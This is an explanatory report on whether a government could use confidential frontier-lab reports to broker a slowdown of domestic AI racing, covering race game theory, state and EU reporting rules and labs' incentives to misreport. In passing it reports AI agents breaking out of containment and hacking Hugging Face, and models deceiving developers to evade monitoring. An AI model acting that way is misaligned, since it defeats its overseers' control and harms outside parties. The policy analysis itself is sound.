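# Can a government use confidential reports to slow the race among its own AI labs?

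## What would it mean for a government to broker coordination among its AI labs?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and most of their chief executives have said publicly that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Governments are starting to receive confidential reports from frontier labs. In these reports, a lab gives a public body information about its models, risks or plans that it keeps from its rivals and the public. An official who reads the reports from every lab in the country knows how far along each one is, which no single lab knows.

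A government body acts as a broker when it uses this position to help the labs agree on common conduct. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to coordinate a country's AI projects, and so reduce corporate racing, while the US government keeps a light touch. By July 2026 this was also a practical problem, because more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

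### Why labs that want to be careful may rush

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for a lab to go faster than it would like the industry as a whole to go. One is the commercial prize for arriving first. The other is that a disaster caused by speed would harm everyone, so each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed adds.

A small model shows how the two combine. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, presents it for two countries, but it also applies to two labs. Each lab chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to develop carefully or to rush by taking effort away from safety. The first lab to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) receives A, and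 the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful lab's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either rushes, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

Take A = 10, B = 0, x = 0.1 and c = 2. The expected payoffs are these, with Lab 1's figure first:

| | Lab 2 is careful | Lab 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 is careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
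| **Lab 1 rushes** | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

A lab that rushes alone wins nine times in ten, so it expects 9 minus the loss of 2, or 7. Its careful rival expects 1 minus the same loss, or −1. If Lab 2 is careful, Lab 1 gets 7 by rushing and 5 by being careful. If Lab 2 rushes, Lab 1 gets 3 by rushing and loses 1 by being careful. Lab 1 therefore does better by rushing whatever Lab 2 does. The same is true for Lab 2, so both rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither lab is reckless or misunderstands the danger.

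The result depends on the numbers, though. A lab that rushes against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize, here 4, and loses c. If c rises from 2 to 5, rushing alone yields only 4, less than the 5 from mutual care. Rushing is still the better response to a rushing rival (0 against −4), so the game now has two stable outcomes, mutual care and mutual rushing. Which one the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will turn up.

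Some people think the stag hunt describes the race better. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, uses a slightly different model in which each side either builds superintelligence or does not. If winning is worth W and losing control of the AI costs D, a side that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a game where restraint can hold. The argument is weakest on the ratio of D to W, because nobody has measured how the people who decide value the two outcomes. One commenter on the essay observed that an executive who expects fast AI progress to save him from dying of old age will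 value winning a great deal.

The help labs need depends on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, it is enough to show each lab that the others are being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information doesn't help unless someone also changes the payoffs, because a lab that is certain its rival is careful still gets 7 by rushing and only 5 by not rushing.

Competition between labs can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies became much more interested in it. In this report, "firm-level race" means only the harmful kind of competition, in which labs in one country each take less care or time because they fear that another will overtake them.

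### Two races at once

Governments also compete over AI, and a race between countries is called an interstate race. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives, and these races intensify each other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments that believe they are in an arms race with a foreign power drop rules at home, which removes one of the few constraints on the labs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology.

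A policy that slows the race among a country's own labs can intensify its race with another country. Suppose the United States merged all its labs into one project. Racing between American companies would mostly stop, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that the effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooled computing power could speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. A longer lead would leave more room to slow down later. On the other hand, China might respond by centralizing its own effort, and a project that politicians had justified as the way to beat China would be hard to pause when pausing mattered. Forethought was unsure which effect would be larger, but tentatively guessed that racing between the two countries would intensify.

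The RAND arithmetic gives one reason for worry. With c = 5 and a prize of 10, two labs can sustain mutual care. Suppose the players are two governments instead, and the prize doubles to 20 because for a state it includes military advantage. If c is still 5, rushing against a careful rival adds 8 to the expected prize, which is more than c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. But c may be higher for a government. A company can lose no more than it owns, while a government answers for a whole population and may count far more of the damage. A large enough c would restore the stag hunt. The model cannot settle which game governments would face, because that depends on how officials weigh the prize against the damage.

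Labs that act together against foreign rivals, at their government's direction or with its encouragement, can be called a national competitor even if they don't merge.

### The instruments

Antitrust law is meant to keep rival firms competing, so that customers get lower prices and more choice. US law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court might treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that even milder cooperation with competitors on safety will draw regulators' attention.

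A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects defined conduct from antitrust liability if the parties meet stated conditions. It might let labs compare the results of tests for dangerous capabilities as long as they did not discuss prices or customers.

Shared testing means evaluating several labs' models through one body or by one method. This makes the results comparable, whereas rivals learn little from a lab's announcement that it passed its own test. In the United States, the obvious body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

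Under a pacing agreement, labs agree to delay or limit the training, internal use or release of more capable models. The agreement need not halt development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean that training continues, but companies take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

### What a broker can do that labs cannot

Labs could in principle coordinate on their own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze two profit-maximizing firms without a government and find that restraint can hold if the danger is high enough, but is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. A firm that keeps its progress secret for some months can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. The labs cannot easily solve this by showing each other their work,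 since each would be giving trade secrets to a competitor. They can show the same work to a government, so the first thing a broker adds is knowledge of how far along every lab is.

A government broker could tell each lab that the others were keeping to the terms, without revealing how any of them worked. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction-level risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A broker's assurance would help only if the labs trusted the broker and it had seen enough to justify that trust.

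Even convening, which seems the least of these powers, gives a government some influence, because a chief executive can ignore a competitor's invitation more comfortably than one from the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a common set of voluntary safety commitments there on September 29, 2026. Gan points out that the accord carries no penalties and does not address how fast the labs develop, which shows the limits of convening.

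If antitrust law prevents the labs from making an agreement, only the government can permit it. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

The government can also enforce coordination, which is what resolves the prisoner's dilemma, if anything does. In the first table, a fine of 3 on any lab that rushes would cut the payoff from rushing alone from 7 to 4. That is below the 5 from mutual care, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A fine above 4 makes care the better choice whatever the other lab does. If the threat is credible, no lab ever pays the fine. The threat also has to cover every lab, because in Gan's model rivals slow down only part of the way when one lab holds back, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

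### What brokering is not

Under regulation by command, the government tells labs what they must do, whether or not they agree. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a regime of this type, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. Command requires no agreement among rivals, so it avoids most of the antitrust difficulty, but the regulator must already know what to order and have the legal power to do so. A broker can start with less knowledge and legal power, because the labs supply much of the content of the agreement.

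In practice, brokering and regulation overlap. A broker that can impose fines is partly a regulator, and labs often agree to things because they expect an order if they refuse. Brokering is distinct because the government negotiates the terms with the labs, and the labs remain separate private companies that keep competing over everything the terms don't cover.

In a merger, the labs, or their AI projects, stop being separate and become one organization under one management, whoever owns it. Forethought tentatively judged that such a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in one place. It also noted that teams inside a single project might still race each other.

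Nationalization changes who owns a lab, but it does not guarantee coordination, because a state could nationalize one lab and leave the others racing it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports nationalization because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Months earlier, Adam Thierer had argued against such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even state ownership.

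### Two hypotheses and an awkward third

One hypothesis is that brokering reduces racing overall. Domestic labs would no longer rush and take less care out of fear of each other, and foreign rivals would not speed up enough to cancel the gain. The competing hypothesis is that brokering replaces the race between labs with a race between countries, in which the domestic labs compete together and sacrifice the same care to beat another country.

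Both predict that labs at home will stop undercutting each other on safety, so evidence that American companies have done so doesn't help distinguish the two. The useful evidence is how fast the country develops AI overall, what its government does with any lead, and how foreign governments respond.

The third possibility is that brokering mainly protects the firms taking part. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mostly shield incumbents and their profits. When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claimed that his fears "conveniently crush his competition." Even well-meant arrangements can protect incumbents. Forlini (2026), in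 *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would receive the details of the government's plan for vetting new models, which would leave newcomers outside that group unable to prepare for the tests.

This third possibility is compatible with either of the others, since an agreement might both slow the labs and enrich them. The case to watch for is an agreement that enriches the labs without slowing them. If labs agreed to delay selling their best models but kept training and using them internally at full speed, customers would have less to choose from and the race would continue out of public view.

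## What do confidential reports tell a government about its labs?

The American reporting rule that came closest to showing officials each lab's progress lasted fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department which training runs it had under way or planned and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and how it protected them. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 Commerce proposed to collect reports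 every quarter, each looking six months ahead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposal.

An official could have used those reports to compare the labs' next training runs by date and size. The states that later passed laws were worried instead that a model might cause a catastrophe, and their laws require information relevant to that risk.

### The channels in late 2026

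The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The other reporting channels are either voluntary or set up under European or Chinese rules.

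| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | What | When | Confidentiality and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Large developers (for incidents, all frontier developers), to the state Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab specifies; incidents within 15 days | Exempt from public-records law; only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries; the state may forward incident reports |
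| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same companies, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Summaries every three months unless the office agrees otherwise; incidents within 72 hours; ownership every two years | Exempt from public-records law; the office may forward both summaries and incident reports |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Labs that signed, to the European Commission's AI Office | Safety framework; a report on each model; serious incidents | Model report by release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Officials must protect trade secrets, and may share with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement |
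| **CAISI agreements** | Labs that agree, to CAISI | Access to models for testing | Before and after release | Set by each agreement |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Labs that agree, to the institute | Access to models for testing | Case by case | Set by each agreement |
| **China's filing system** | Companies offering generative AI to the public, to the Cyberspace Administration | Security self-assessment, sources of training data, keyword filters, test questions | Before launch | The regulator publishes the names of approved services |

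Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control. The quarterly summaries are the most useful to a broker because they cover models that a lab is running but may not have released. Neither law lists what a summary must contain.

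Incident reports contain less information. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Few events qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

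In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. An official who relied only on the mandatory reports would not have learned of the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to fix.

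California may soon require AI labs to report more. In November, a state agency working with outside experts recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, and transparency about automated AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also wanted the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

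New York is still setting up its AI oversight office, which made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The office can also write rules requiring additional reports "to facilitate safety and transparency," according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter a great deal, because the office might use it to ask for training schedules without going back to the legislature, though a lab would surely dispute that a start date has anything to do with safety.

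A third state law, signed in Illinois in July, requires labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction did at the time, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

The EU probably learns the most. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives labs a way to comply with the AI Act. Most of the leading American labs signed it, although xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. A signatory's model report describes the model, how the lab built it, what risks the lab found and why it decided to go ahead. In its safety framework, the lab must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The Act itself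 requires a lab to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The Commission may therefore have the best official forecasts of American labs' progress, but it cannot broker a deal in Washington.

The US federal government relies on labs' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the framework to the breaches by rogue agents a few weeks earlier. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*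 (Wang, 2026) noted that officials had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would start to use it. The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether the framework includes any questions about labs' plans.

Britain's institute has no legal right to the models it tests, and in September 2026 this began to limit its access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models first "because they're American companies." *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Washington was treating early access to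 its labs' models as something even a close ally should wait for. That fits the second hypothesis better than the first, though it is only one episode.

China's system has the widest coverage of products but gives officials little information about a race among labs. Its main purpose is to control the content that reaches the public. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the filing requirement doesn't cover a lab's unreleased models, although officials may ask about them directly.

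### Can an official tell who is ahead?

To work out where each lab stands in a race, a broker would want to know what the lab's unreleased models can do, how much computing power it has, when its next training runs start and finish, and how much of its research AI already does.

The American summaries contain some information about unreleased capability, because assessing a model's danger requires discussing what it can do. But each lab sets its own thresholds and picks its own tests. If Lab A reports that a model has reached its second tier of cyber risk and Lab B reports that one has reached its third, Lab B may be ahead, or it may just set lower thresholds. CAISI avoids this problem when it runs the same test on both models, so its results are probably the federal government's best evidence of relative capability, though they cover only the models that labs hand over.

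A state learns that a developer has passed 10^26 operations of computing power, but this doesn't show which lab is ahead, because every lab near the front has passed that threshold or soon will. The European Code requires more detail. Its documentation form records the computing power and time used to train a model, and the AI Office can ask to see the form, but by then the model is usually on sale.

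No American law in force requires a lab to report its training schedule. The EU's notice and forecasts are the closest substitute, though a forecast under the Code can be a range of dates.

A lab's use of AI in its own research may be the most serious omission. A lab whose models do much of its engineering could get far ahead of its rivals while its public products still looked ordinary. SB 53 makes labs explain in their frameworks how they manage the catastrophic risk of internal use, so a summary might mention research agents that evade oversight, but it need not include how much the agents speed up research. California's November recommendations would start to close this gap if the legislature asks for numbers as well as descriptions of safeguards.

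Even a full report goes out of date. A quarterly summary is about three months old just before the next one arrives and six weeks old on average, plus the time the lab took to write it. The labs also report on different days. Suppose two labs are exactly level and improving at the same speed, and Lab 1 reports on January 1 and Lab 2 on February 15. On March 31 the official has an 89-day-old picture of Lab 1 and a 44-day-old picture of Lab 2, so Lab 2 appears to be 45 days ahead. If the real leads between labs are only a month or two, the error is as big as the lead the official is trying to measure. A common reporting date would fix this distortion. Requiring labs to report events, such as the start of a large training run, would do more, because the official would not have to wait for the end of the quarter.

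### Who may read the reports, and for what purpose?

California holds the internal-use summaries, but the federal government enforces federal antitrust law and deals with foreign governments. SB 53 allows the state to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government. The clause does not mention the summaries, and a lab's lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate, especially as the same law restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 explicitly requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but the only instruction it gives the office about the summaries is to protect them.

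New York's law allows more sharing than California's. The state's office may pass both kinds of report to other governmental entities at its discretion, and those it shares stay exempt from public-records requests. Since the same large labs will file in both states, from 2027 a federal broker could get from New York much of what California may be unable to send. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes a secure channel for sharing among states, using a platform that financial regulators already have.

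A broker has to tell the labs something as well as collect their reports. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. The act doesn't stop an official from using a report privately to decide which chief executive to call first. But telling a worried lab that its rival won't start its next training run until March, which is the reassurance the lab wants, is a disclosure.

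Averages do little to hide each lab's figures when there are so few labs. Suppose a broker announces that three labs plan training runs averaging 4 units of computing power. A lab that plans 3 can work out that the other two average 4.5. If there were only two labs, each could work out the other's figure exactly. California's first public report on incidents, due from January 2027, must contain only anonymized and aggregated information, but it will have the same problem if only one or two labs have filed anything. A broker could safely disclose less, such as that every lab is complying with agreed terms, but only if terms have already been agreed.

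The states collect these reports to learn about catastrophic risk. Neither statute authorizes officials to use them in negotiating a slowdown, though neither expressly forbids it. A cautious broker would ask each lab for written consent to that use. Labs that wanted a slowdown would have reason to consent, but a lab that was ahead in the race would have less reason to.

### The Great American AI Act

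Congress could put the reports in one place. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would write CAISI into law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, require large developers to report critical safety incidents to it, and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

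CAISI's director would receive these reports within 15 days, and law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in danger. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says the draft defines an incident as unauthorized access to a model's weights, failure of its risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control of the model. The law firm's summary mentions no requirement that anyone be hurt. Under that definition, an agent that escaped containment and broke into another company's systems would very likely count.

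The draft also requires audits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would certify "independent verification organizations" to audit whether large developers complied with the transparency requirements. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that incident reports would go to state as well as federal regulators, and that companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions. Such an auditor would catch a lab that ignored its own safety plan, but would have no particular reason to record how far the lab was ahead of its competitors.

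The draft federal law would appeal to a broker because the body that tests the models would also receive the incident reports. But if it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the quarterly summaries, which are the only mandatory American reports about models still inside the lab, would disappear unless the federal law required them too. Even without an override, SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, including one under which the state receives nothing. That provision does not cover the summaries.

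The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In November Newsom was still complaining that Washington had created no meaningful oversight, and he asked Congress to adopt California's new recommendations or treat them as a minimum. Obernolte and Trahan's override would have made federal law closer to a limit on what states could require.

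### Why a lab might misreport

A lab's incentive to overstate or understate its progress depends on how it expects the government to use its report. If officials give defense contracts to whichever lab is ahead, a lab benefits from sounding as advanced as it can. If crossing a threshold brings delays, or if a broker always starts by asking the front-runner to wait, a lab benefits from sounding ordinary. A lab may face both incentives in the same month and claim more progress to the Pentagon than to a safety office. Officials would notice only if the two offices compared their reports, which is another drawback of splitting the reports between governments.

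Testing catches a lab that exaggerates its model's abilities much better than one that understates them. The exaggerating lab has to produce a model that performs as advertised, while a lab that wants to look harmless can submit an older or weaker version and keep the best one for its own researchers. Evaluators stationed inside the lab would make that substitution harder.

The penalties alone are too small to deter a lab from hiding a model. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with just enough revenue to count as large, $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose less than a day's revenue. New York can charge up to $3 million for a repeat violation, or a little over two days' revenue. A lab that considered only the money would accept either fine in exchange for a month's lead.

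Both states ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a lab manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These bans might not cover a false claim about a training date, since it might not concern risk. Federal law is tougher, because anyone who knowingly gives a federal agency materially false information can go to prison. But it doesn't require a lab to volunteer information, and labs choose whether to give CAISI access.

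A lab can therefore stay silent about a risk more easily than it can lie about it. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a lab that does fewer assessments has fewer to summarize. It can't stop altogether, because it must follow its own published framework, which must cover internal use. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If labs learn that candid summaries lead to requests to slow down, their lawyers will advise them to write shorter summaries.

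Employees are a partial check on what labs report. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who only knows that the next model is finishing early would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and it isn't obvious what violation the engineer would be reporting.

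A broker would also have trouble interpreting a lab's silence. The lab might be hiding a large advance, or it might have fallen behind and not want its investors or the Pentagon to find out. If the broker wrongly assumed an advance and warned the other labs, they might speed up to compete with a lab that was no longer in contention.

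## Would a broker that sees every lab make them race less?

A broker that got past these difficulties and knew where every lab stood would still have to decide what to tell them. Telling them everything could help, because a lab that thinks its rivals are closer than they are will hurry for no reason. The American atomic bomb project began partly from fear that Germany was ahead, and Albert Einstein later said that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But in several formal models of races, labs can also become more reckless when they learn more about each other.

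### How knowledge can add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

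A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if µ is 10.

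Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. What it picks depends on what it knows.

In the first case, no team knows any capability, including its own. A lab could be in this position if it knows its budget but not how hard the remaining problems are. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en).

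If each team knows only its own capability x, the weak teams take the largest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it. If e = 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, because the leader has a 0.4 chance of success and the runner-up values that success half as much as its own. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win. The leader chooses a lower safety level when the gap is smaller.

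| What the teams know | Safety (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Own capability x | x/k, where k = en − e + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every capability | Δ/e for the winner | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to this |

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks:

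| | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nothing** | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| **Each knows its own capability** | 33% | 78% | 67% |
| **Everyone knows everything** | 42% | 67% | 67% |

For two bitter rivals with µ = 2, each step toward openness raises the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the outcome is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak. If they also know each other's capabilities, a small gap between the top two is enough, and that happens much more often. As µ grows, the risk with n teams shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ when capabilities are private, but only to 1/µ when every team knows them.

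The middle column shows an exception. When enmity is milder and the teams differ little in skill, openness is safer than privacy. For two teams with e = 0.5, the two risks are equal at µ = 5/3, and openness lowers the risk below that value and raises it above.

A broker can't make a lab forget its own capability, so it can't use the top row and must choose between the lower two. That choice appears to matter little in the United States, which has at least five frontier labs. With five teams, shown in the last column, the risk is 67 percent in both rows, because some team is nearly always close to the leader and every team more or less knows it.

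### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic because luck matters in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A side's chance of winning is exp(m × its score) divided by the sum of that expression for both sides, where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A side with a 0.2-point lead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

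They compare a race in which each side knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When m is close to zero, disclosure makes little difference, because cutting corners gives almost no advantage and both sides are careful. At moderate values of m, disclosure lowers the average risk. At high values it raises the average risk, as long as enmity is also high and capabilities vary enough. In their main example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, disclosure goes from lowering the risk to raising it at m = 6.

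Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. The average combines these opposite effects, and decisiveness determines which is larger.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union provided an example of each kind of news. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force, which already believed it was far behind, pressed ahead with its own missiles. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. An accurate count might have calmed the Americans. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957, was accurate news that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite program he had been content to leave slow. The United States had a satellite in orbit four months after Sputnik.

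Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The missile case is also an awkward example, because the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. By then the program had budgets and supporters of its own.

The race among AI labs probably isn't very decisive for ordinary products. A lab that is a month late with a better chatbot loses some customers and can win them back. If AI starts doing most AI research, however, a small advantage could compound, and m would rise. The bomb project followed a similar pattern. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans and British had a fairly good idea of what a bomb would require, and they raced. If AI follows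 this pattern, publishing the labs' positions would be fairly safe early on and most dangerous late, when officials would most want to do it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when enmity is high, both sides are less careful if every lab can cause a disaster than if only the winner can, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This holds whatever the two sides know. Frontier labs seem to fit the first case, since a lab in third place can also lose control of a model.

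### Do labs relax when they learn they are behind?

The hopeful half of Emery-Xu and colleagues' result requires a trailing competitor to accept being behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that it does if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. In either case, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

People behaved less patiently in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five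 rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect of position on its own was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

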